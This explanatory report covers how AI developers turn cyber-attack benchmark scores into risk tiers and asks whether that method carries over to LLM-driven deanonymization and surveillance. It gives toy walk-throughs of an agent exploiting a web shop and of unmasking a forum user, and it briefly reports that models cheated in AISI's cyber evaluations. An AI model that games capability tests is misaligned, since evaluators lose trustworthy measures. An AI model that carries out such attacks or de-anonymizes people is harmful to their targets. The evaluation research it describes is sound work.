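# From cyber attack benchmarks to risk tiers, and what carries over to privacy attacks and surveillance

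## What capability tiers are and what hacking and privacy tests measure

A capability tier is a named grade of dangerous ability, such as "High" or "Critical", that triggers safeguards when an AI model reaches it. Developers set out their tiers in safety frameworks, which are public documents stating which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Most frameworks cover hacking. Companies and government institutes give models hacking exercises, convert the scores into a judgement such as "helps novices attack" or "attacks without human help", and restrict the model accordingly. The frameworks do not commonly cover privacy attacks, which are methods of learning something about a person that the person did not disclose to the attacker. Language models can now carry out some of these attacks cheaply.

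### Safety frameworks and their tiers

The first frameworks date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen companies have followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an association of large developers, so its reports are insiders' accounts of the practice. The basic rule is that if a model shows a certain ability, the developer adds certain protections or stops. The developer first decides whether the model could enable extreme harm if released with no extra protection, and then whether the model with its protections is safe enough to release or to train further.

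OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For hacking, the framework also calls for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet that tier's standard. OpenAI first designated a model, Astra, as Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model needs suitable tools and access, but it can then discover new flaws in a wide range of hardened software and write working attacks on them with no step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The wording of these tiers may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite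 under way in August 2026, prompted by models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is the stated point at which a model enters a tier. It describes something a model can do or help someone do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such a description does not include a probability or a number of victims.

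A risk threshold contains both. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In the simplest case the two multiply:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose releasing a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The added risk would be 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year, and a company with a risk threshold would have decided beforehand whether that is too much. Older industries also set risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable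 below one in a million.

Aviation regulators can set such numbers because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little comparable data or understanding. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model.

Capability tiers are still only loosely linked to expected harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a rating exercise from December 2025, gave OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states the company's risk tolerance fully in numbers, as probability times severity. OpenAI defines "severe harm" in numbers (death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), but it attaches no probability to any specific risk. Outsiders can therefore learn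 from a "High" rating roughly what a model can do, but they have to guess how much harm to expect from it.

Compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, are cruder. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, but a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a huge one harmless. The Frontier Model Forum would therefore use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, as would Koessler and colleagues. Meta has added an outcome-based threshold, for which it identifies an intolerable event and a scenario leading to it, then assesses whether the model would uniquely enable that scenario.

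### A hacking task and an unmasking task

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a hacking exercise that the attacker solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In an easy, invented example, the evaluators set up a mock web shop on an isolated machine and put the flag "blue-heron-42" in the administrator's invoice. The model receives the shop's address, a command line and the instruction to find the flag. It opens an account, places an order and views its own invoice, at an address ending in 118. The shop never checks whether an invoice belongs to the person requesting it, so when the model changes 118 to 117, it sees a stranger's invoice. The model then writes a few lines of code to request every invoice from 1 upwards and finds the flag in invoice 1, which is the administrator's. It submits the flag, and a program compares it with the stored one and marks the task as solved.

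Nobody has to judge the quality of the work, because the string either matches or it doesn't. The missing check on invoices also makes the break-in a decisive exploit, meaning one technical success that by itself gives the attacker what they wanted.

CTFs have known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a CTF gives the model an explicit objective, while a real intruder works under ambiguity, and that solutions to public tasks may have leaked into the training data. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, budget and attempts that evaluators give a model to bring out its best performance. Developers have no common standard for elicitation, so scores are hard to compare across companies.

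Deanonymization is the privacy attack with the best measurements so far. It links a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity, or to another account of the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were already known because their public biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts into a profile, removing names, handles and personal web addresses but keeping employers, demographic details and interests.

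A made-up example of such a profile is a hardware engineer who moved from Lisbon to Toronto, studied physics, once ran a small weather-station project and coaches youth rowing. An AI agent with web search receives this description and is told to identify the person. It searches for the weather-station project, finds an old conference programme with several possible speakers, and checks each one's career against the rowing and the move to Canada. It then returns a name or abstains, and the researchers compare any name with the LinkedIn link they had removed. In the study, the agent correctly named about two thirds of the users, for $1 to $4 per profile, though people who link their own LinkedIn page are surely easier to find than people who are hiding.

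In the experiment, researchers can check the agent's answer against the removed link, as they would check a flag in a hacking test, but a real attacker has no stored answer to compare with. Lermen and colleagues had the same problem when they ran the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with identifying details partly redacted. They had to judge the proposed names by hand, and they concede that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of these identifications.

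### Precision and recall

An attack that can abstain needs two scores. Recall is the share of matchable people, meaning those who could be correctly matched, that the attack matches correctly. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct. If an attack on 100 matchable people reports 60 matches, 54 of them correct, and abstains on the other 40 people, its recall is 54% and its precision is 90%.

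recall = 54 / 100 = 54%

precision = 54 / 60 = 90%

The six wrong matches matter because each attributes an account to someone who didn't write it. An attacker can reduce these errors by requiring more confidence before naming anyone. If the attack reported only its 20 surest matches and all were right, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. Researchers therefore quote recall at a fixed precision, such as "recall at 90% precision".

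Both scores depend on the size of the candidate pool, which is the set of people or accounts among which an attack searches for a match. A larger pool makes the search harder. With only two candidates, a random guess is right half the time. Precision also depends on how many targets have a match in the pool. Suppose we add 900 people who have none to the example, and the attack wrongly matches 2% of them. That makes 18 more false matches. Recall is still 54%, but precision drops to 54 out of 78, or 69%. In most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues gave every target a true match, which they describe as the best case for the attacker.

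### Four steps from hacking scores to tiers

A hacking score doesn't become a tier by itself. The conversion takes four steps.

1. Evaluators assemble hacking tasks and grade them by difficulty, for example by how long a skilled person needs for each.

2. They reduce a model's many scores to one difficulty level, the hardest grade of task that the model solves at or above a chosen success rate. That rate, perhaps 10% or 50%, is the success cutoff. A lower cutoff generally gives the same model a higher level.

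3. They match the level to a tier by way of a threat model: a stated account of who attacks, what they seek, which steps they must take and what they lack.

4. They check the match against something closer to real attacks, using trials with people and simulated networks.

The third step matters a lot because the effect of a model's skill depends on who uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this by placing a harmful outcome behind a gate. Each attacker has part of a ladder, made of expertise, money, access and tools, and a model adds rungs. A criminal group that lacks only a programmer may reach the top of the gate with a modest model, while a novice with the same model remains far below it. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

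Most frameworks use two threat models for hacking, and the fourth step has a test for each. The first is novice uplift, which is how much more an unskilled person can do with a model than with other available tools. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial in which one group works with the model and another with, say, a search engine. The second is autonomous operation, in which a model given only a goal completes a whole operation without human steering. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can safely run a complete attack. Ranges are more realistic than single CTFs, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may have no defenders. The Forum also lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question, so even a well-tested hacking tier is not an estimate of harm.

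### One target or many

A stalker who deanonymizes an ex-partner's forum account has carried out a privacy attack, which ends once the stalker has the name. Surveillance, as used here, is an actor's continuing collection and analysis of information about many people. It may use deanonymization thousands of times without reaching a set endpoint.

The two also differ in cost and method. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, 100,000 profiles would cost $100,000 to $400,000, a small sum for a state agency but a large one for a stalker. Some techniques work only with a large set of targets. In one experiment, the researchers had a language model compare proposed matches in pairs to rank them by plausibility. The number of errors also grows with scale. If the attack in the example above ran on 100,000 matchable people with the same scores, it would attach 6,000 accounts to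 the wrong person.

Current frameworks were not written with privacy harms in mind. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, it is measurable, severe, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Deanonymization is measurable, and exposure may well be irremediable, because a hostile reader can't be made to forget a name. Severity is the harder condition to meet. Unmasking one person is far less severe than causing thousands of deaths, and surveillance does harm on a large scale only through many smaller injuries. The cyber tiers have a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh help spread across many novice attackers against help that lets one attacker cause enormous harm.

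Hacking is well suited to tiers partly because, as CSIS observes, whole operations take place online and developers can easily check whether code works. A break-in also has an end point, which a test can represent with a flag. An attacker who identifies anonymous people gets no confirmation that the identifications are correct, and an agency's surveillance of a city has no final step. Anyone setting tiers for privacy attacks and surveillance therefore has to determine which of the four steps depend on features that only hacking has.

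## Turning capture-the-flag success rates into a difficulty level

A count of solved tasks is of little use without knowing how hard each task is. A model that solves 30 out of 40 tasks may have solved the 30 easiest, or it may have solved some very hard ones and failed a few that a student could do. Evaluators therefore grade their tasks by difficulty, usually before they test any model. They base the grades on the time human competitors took, the experience a person would need, scored features of the attack, or the working time an expert would need.

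### Grading the tasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) grades the difficulty of 40 CTF tasks by how long the first team to solve each one took. The tasks come from hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and their first solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times predicted model performance well. The best of the eight models tested solved tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved a task with a longer time without hints. Because the times come from the fastest team on each task, they probably understate how long a typical professional would need.

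The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades tasks on a four-level scale based on experience. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, an apprentice-level task suits someone with less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years. Officials can easily understand these grades, which suggest what kind of attacker a model could replace. But years of experience are a rough measure of skill, and someone has to judge how many years a task requires.

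The security company Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, scores the attack itself. Its SOLVE system rates how hard it is to find a flaw and write a working exploit, normally on a scale from 0 to 10. Tasks below 4 are Easy and suit newcomers to security research. Medium tasks score from 4 to 6.9, Hard tasks from 7 to 8.9, and Expert tasks higher still. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system to whole operations by adding reconnaissance, staying hidden, social engineering (deceiving people to get access) and planning. Graders split an operation into steps and score each skill against a written table. For breadth of reconnaissance, for example, a single scan of an address supplied by the task scores 1, while a hardened target with active countermeasures against reconnaissance scores 10.

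Irregular combines the skill scores for a step with a formula that gives most weight to the hardest skill:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the scores for the n separate skills. Skills that the step doesn't need score 0 and would each add e⁰ = 1, so the subtraction cancels them out. If writing the exploit scores 3.0 and staying hidden scores 1.9, the step scores 3.2, only slightly more than the exploit alone. Two skills at 3.0 give 3.7. The graders use the same formula to combine the steps of an operation, then add one fifth of the planning score.

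Irregular's worked example is a ten-step espionage operation modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4 (Easy), but the whole operation scores 5.4 (Medium), so a long chain of easy steps can earn a higher grade than any single step. Irregular calls the total coarse and reports the step scores beside it, because two operations with the same total can require quite different skills.

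Working time gives difficulty a natural unit. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used measured expert times for over a third of its tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may be faster or slower. Because horizons are measured in minutes, evaluators can meaningfully say that one has doubled, which they can't say of a level that rises from 2 to 4 on a five-grade scale.

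### From a curve to one number

Once the tasks have grades, evaluators can reduce a model's results to a single difficulty level using the method in Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025). They run each task several times, because models perform inconsistently, and plot the percentage of successful attempts at each grade. The curve usually starts near 100% on easy tasks, drops over the middle grades and ends near zero. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success cutoff, for example 10%. Evaluators set the cutoff before seeing the curve, because otherwise they could choose it to get the level they wanted.

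Suppose, as an invented example, that model A succeeds on 95, 80, 45, 12 and 2% of attempts at grades 1 to 5, and that we join the five points with straight lines. The line crosses 10% between grades 4 and 5:

4 + (12 − 10) / (12 − 2) = 4.2

It crosses 50% between grades 2 and 3:

2 + (80 − 50) / (80 − 45) ≈ 2.9

The plain average of the five rates is 47%. An evaluator could thus correctly place model A near the top of the range or in the middle of it. The 10% level describes the hardest tasks that A can sometimes do, and the 50% level describes those it completes about half the time.

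Two more invented models make the differences clearer.

| Model | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Average | Level at 10% | Level at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 45% | 12% | 2% | 47% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| B | 60% | 55% | 50% | 40% | 29% | 47% | above 5 | 3.0 |
| C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 2% | 21% | 4.2 | below 1 |

A and B have the same average, but B solves the hardest tasks 29% of the time and A almost never does, so B is the greater concern for someone worried about rare, severe attacks. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If half the tasks were grade 1 and the other grades shared the rest equally, A's average would rise to 65% with no change in the model, while its levels would stay at 4.2 and 2.9.

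The levels also hide some differences. A and C both have a level of 4.2 at the 10% cutoff, although C fails most of the easiest tasks. At the 50% cutoff, A and B have almost the same level. Irregular concedes that a single number loses detail, but defends using one because people who must make decisions about a model often need it.

Even the full curve doesn't show how successes are spread across the tasks within a grade. A's 12% at grade 4 could mean that it solves each of 25 tasks about one time in eight, or that it solves three of them every time and the other 22 never. In the second case A has a dependable skill, perhaps in cryptography, and its failures on the other tasks would not matter to an attacker who needed only that skill.

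A low cutoff makes sense for attackers who can try again after a failure, but low success rates are hard to measure. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this noise by using many tasks per grade, but long, hard tasks are scarce. The suite AISI used to estimate time horizons had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

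### How quickly the scores have risen

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own hard tasks, which it keeps private, success stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. These figures are averages over the strongest models of each period, and some of the gain came from better software around the models. AISI found that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

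Late in 2025, the best models solved about half of AISI's apprentice tasks and over half of Irregular's hard ones, even though Irregular says its hard tasks need advanced or expert skills. The two sets of labels therefore don't correspond. Readers of a safety report can't compare a label like "hard" or "apprentice" with the same label elsewhere unless they know the tasks and the test conditions.

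Time horizons have a common unit, but estimates of their trends have been revised often. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Some of the difference may come from the starting date, because the earlier data went back to 2023. Leaving out each model in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the later estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

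The safety research firm Lyptus Research found a similar speed-up in a study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The firm also estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of roughly three hours, at a 50% cutoff and with a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The direction is the same in all these series, but the exact speed is much less certain, for reasons that also affect the levels themselves.

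### Leaked solutions and saturated suites

A model that trained on a leaked solution could recall the answer to a task that took the first team ten hours, and evaluators would credit it with the skill to solve it. Evaluators call this contamination. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit it by choosing recent tasks for Cybench. Nearly half came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models train on newer data, so the release dates no longer protect against contamination. Irregular notes that some older models' published Cybench scores include a downward correction for contamination.

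A model can rarely exploit a known flaw from memory alone. Even if it has read about the flaw, it may still have to set up the software, reach the vulnerable code and adapt the exploit to the target system. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* therefore treats success on known flaws as a mixture of reasoning and recall, which is evidence of skill but poor evidence that the model could discover a new flaw.

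A public suite gradually loses its value as a test, and the usual remedy is to keep the tasks private. For *CyScenarioBench*, a suite of multi-step attacks, Irregular studies real incidents, then builds networks and decision sequences from scratch and doesn't release them. But outsiders have to take private tests on trust. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2024 that others could not readily run the tests of AISI and OpenAI.

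A suite can also become too easy. When the best models solve almost everything, the curve no longer falls to the cutoff and evaluators get only a lower bound, like the "above 5" for invented model B. This has happened to AISI's suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the testers removed the token limit. AISI could still calculate horizons only because it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and it admits that this cap understates what the models can do.

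Saturation also makes unequal models look alike. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the early confusion about Mythos Preview to this. The April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but several of the benchmarks first used to compare them were nearly saturated. Newer, unsaturated benchmarks revealed the gap. A saturated suite can still confirm that a model has passed a given level, and Irregular would keep such suites for that and for comparing smaller models. But they can't measure a model's upper limit, so a developer can't use them to argue that a model falls short of a higher tier.

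### Tools and budgets

Differences in elicitation can change the difficulty level substantially. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original set-up needed.

The token budget can matter even more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes joint work with Irregular in which both organisations gave models far larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. With a 10% cutoff, that model would reach the grade only with the larger budget. A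 run with the larger budget cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Many attackers could afford that, so I would trust the high-budget result when judging risk.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these determine the level at a low cutoff. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so a cap that had little effect on an older model's results can greatly understate what a newer one can do.

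METR (2026), the non-profit behind the time-horizon method, sensibly suggests that evaluators can report the raw score at any reasonable budget if extra spending hardly changes it, but need a measure that accounts for spending if more money still brings large gains. One candidate is Irregular's cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If 20 attempts at $10 each produced four successes, the cost per success would be $50. AISI also wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns and time, which only some organisations do. Without those limits, outsiders can't tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test ended too soon.

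### Hints about where to look

An agent in a CTF is told that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. In one Cybench task, MOTP, the agent receives a login server's address and eight files, including the server's source code. One file contains the username and password. Another has a faulty comparison that lets an attacker bypass the one-time passwords. Finding both takes some skill, but an intruder attacking a company's network doesn't start with such a short list of places to search.

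Zhang and colleagues also ran their tasks with questions that lead towards the flag as explicit hints. On the MOTP task, GPT-4o failed the question about which file contained the password bypass. The next question named that file, and the model went on to find the flag. This run would score as a full success if only the flag counts, or 80% if all five questions count. Neither score shows that the model could have found the flaw alone, so a difficulty level based on guided runs shouldn't be compared with one based on unguided runs.

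FrontierCyber removes most of this help. Its targets are real phones, databases, browsers and other systems, with no planted flaws and no directions about where to look. A hidden flag or similar marker still shows whether the model succeeded. The testers also place markers along the way. On one kind of phone task, they install an app whose distinctive name the browser should not be able to see. If the name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches its goal.

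The drawback of this realism is that nobody knows beforehand how hard a task is, because nobody knows the solution. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how closely experts have already examined the code. After the runs, it corrects the prediction using the attacks that models found. This is partly circular, because the models' results help to set the grades used to measure them. Difficulty also changes as researchers publish flaws and vendors patch them. Irregular therefore doesn't consider a June run of one model comparable with a September run of another, even on the same version of the suite.

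### Checkable success and a single scale

The calculation depends on automatic checking of success. A suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each produces 1,000 results per model, and testing several budgets multiplies that number. A program needs very little compute to compare 1,000 strings with the right answers. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task, which shows that the task can be solved and that a failure isn't due to a broken server.

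A correct flag proves that the model obtained the string, but the model may have done so without needing the intended skill. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone still has to examine how the models succeeded. Checkability also affects how well models perform. According to AISI, extra computing helps most where an agent can test its own work, for example by running an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget.

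The method also needs tasks that evaluators can rank on one scale of difficulty that holds for both models and people. In hacking, such a ranking holds only roughly. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. How models compare with each other also depends on the suite. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

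These irregularities are acceptable as long as the success rate still falls clearly from the easy grades to the hard ones. If the rate rose and fell from grade to grade, the curve could cross the cutoff several times, and the model would have no single difficulty level to match to a tier.

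## Matching difficulty levels to named risk tiers

A company can't judge how dangerous a difficulty level of 4.2 is until someone works out what an attacker could do with it. Analysts do this with a threat model, in which they list the steps of an attack, identify the ones that hold attackers back, and state the smallest sets of abilities that would be enough to complete the attack. They can then check whether an AI model has one of those sets, and the company can decide whether that puts the AI model in a risk tier.

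### The steps of an attack and its bottlenecks

Many threat models for hacking start from the Cyberattack Chain, a list of seven stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious code (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses it against a flaw (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), controls the compromised machine remotely (command and control), and steals or destroys something (actions on objectives).

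Google DeepMind built an evaluation on this chain. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and records of break-ins from the security firm Mandiant. From these they drew seven typical attacks, including phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages), malware and denial of service. They chose attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

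They then looked for the bottlenecks in each attack, the stages that are hardest for attackers in time, effort, knowledge or scale. Mandiant's data includes timelines of real attacks, and they also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. The researchers concede that such estimates are subjective and depend on context.

Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 5 days of reconnaissance, 60 days to find and exploit a flaw, and 5 days for everything else. A model that cuts reconnaissance time by 90% reduces the total from 70 days to 65.5. A model that halves the time needed to find and exploit the flaw reduces it to 40. The first model would have a more impressive test score on reconnaissance tasks, but the second would help the attackers far more because it shortens the bottleneck.

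Rodriguez and colleagues want evaluators to measure this change in cost directly. They compare this to tracking inflation with a basket of typical goods. Evaluators would use a basket of typical attacks and record how much time a model saves at each bottleneck, how reliably it does the work, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets.

As a trial, they ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private tasks from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. It solved both of the simplest tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones (14%) and 1 of 12 hard ones (8%). By the cutoff method, the model's level is "easy" at 50% and somewhere between "medium" and "hard" at 10%. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, with no breakthrough in what they could do. Later models have made that conclusion obsolete. The study also found that evaluators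 pay much attention to exploitation and little to reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping a foothold, although models showed significant potential in all three.

### Sufficient sets of abilities

An attacker can usually reach the same goal by several routes. Irregular therefore describes a threat model as a list of alternative combinations of abilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination.

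In an invented threat model, an attacker steals a company's customer database. Route A starts by deceiving an employee, and route B starts by exploiting a flaw in a server. Both then require lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network) and some skill in avoiding detection. The table shows the minimum level required for each ability, on a five-grade scale, and the levels of two invented models.

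| | Phishing | Exploitation | Lateral movement | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A requires | 3 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Route B requires | – | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Model X | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Model Y | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Model X can complete route B, so it poses the risk. Model Y can't complete either route because its lateral movement is too weak, even though its average level is 4.1 and X's is about 3. Ranking the models by average ability would wrongly put Y above X.

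The result also depends on the attacker. A criminal gang whose members can already move through networks at grade 3 could use model Y for the rest of route A, but a novice could not.

The threat model also has to state how often the attacker can try, because that determines the sensible success cutoff. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of 88%:

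1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the first failure sets off an alarm, an attacker with a 10% chance of success per try gets only that one chance. Long chains of steps reduce the odds further. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success and no second try, succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 80% per step, it succeeds about 33% of the time. A model that meets a 50% cutoff on single tasks can therefore be fairly dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on whether the attacker can retry failed steps.

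The rule depends on an accurate list of routes. If analysts overlook a route, a model that can complete it will seem safe. If they include an ability that a route doesn't need, a model that lacks it will also seem safe, so each route should list only the abilities it requires. Where no test covers an ability, as Rodriguez and colleagues found for several stages, evaluators have to decide whether to assume the model has it, and the cautious choice is to assume it does.

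Irregular considers generic threat models inadequate and wants each organisation to develop its own. It left the mapping from difficulty levels to threat models and risk thresholds for later publications, so the published method is much more precise about how to obtain a level than about how to use it.

### Tier wording at six companies

The table below condenses the hacking thresholds of six Frontier Model Forum members, as collected by the Forum as of January 2026. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no patch exists. A hardened target has strong protection, such as up-to-date patches and multi-factor login.

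| Company | Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Single threshold | Gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" in finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Cyber Operations | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
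| Meta | Cyber 1 | Breaks into a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, from start to finish, automatically |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can patch |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale |
| Microsoft | High | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
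| Microsoft | Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in exploiting major flaws, or enables well-resourced experts to use new strategies on hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

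Companies revise these texts, so the table may go out of date. OpenAI restated its Critical threshold in August and September 2026 in nearly the same words, dropping only the description of the model as "tool-augmented". Microsoft also has Low and Medium tiers, for models that can gather public security information or partly automate simple phishing.

The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds, non-expert uplift and autonomous cyberattack, which correspond to novice uplift and autonomous operation. The companies' texts support this only loosely. Only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill, and Amazon's attacker has an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, well above a novice's. Meta and OpenAI clearly describe autonomous attacks. Anthropic covers both dangers in one phrase, "enhance or automate", and Google DeepMind's threshold specifies neither an attacker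 nor a degree of autonomy.

Five of the six companies refer to the discovery of new flaws, but they place it at different risk levels. Microsoft gives it as an example of High. OpenAI puts automated discovery of "operationally relevant" flaws in High and autonomous zero-day exploits in many hardened systems in Critical. A model that helped beginners find major flaws but could do little on its own might therefore be Critical under Microsoft's wording and High or lower under OpenAI's.

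How well defended the target must be varies just as much. Meta describes the target most concretely, giving full patching and multi-factor login as examples. OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened" from "hardened" targets but doesn't define the boundary between them in the threshold. The thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't specify the target's defences. The Forum acknowledges that companies have reached little agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

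The vaguest terms in the table, "significantly", "material", "meaningful" and "sufficient", describe how much a model helps, and none comes with a number. The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement and that this makes tiers hard to compare across companies. A company could define "significant" as, say, a doubling of the share of novices who complete an attack in a controlled trial, which would give readers a specific threshold to dispute. Without such definitions, readers can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing.

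None of the six gives a success rate, a token budget or a number of attempts either. Meta's "reliably" comes closest, since it rules out a model that succeeds once by luck. Anyone matching a difficulty level to one of these tiers therefore has to choose their own cutoff.

Apart from the second half of Microsoft's Critical tier, the thresholds rarely cover how much a model could help highly skilled attackers, such as state-backed hacking groups. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first but notes that they could do the greatest harm.

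### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI has published enough about its recent models for outsiders to see roughly where the test results end and the judgement begins.

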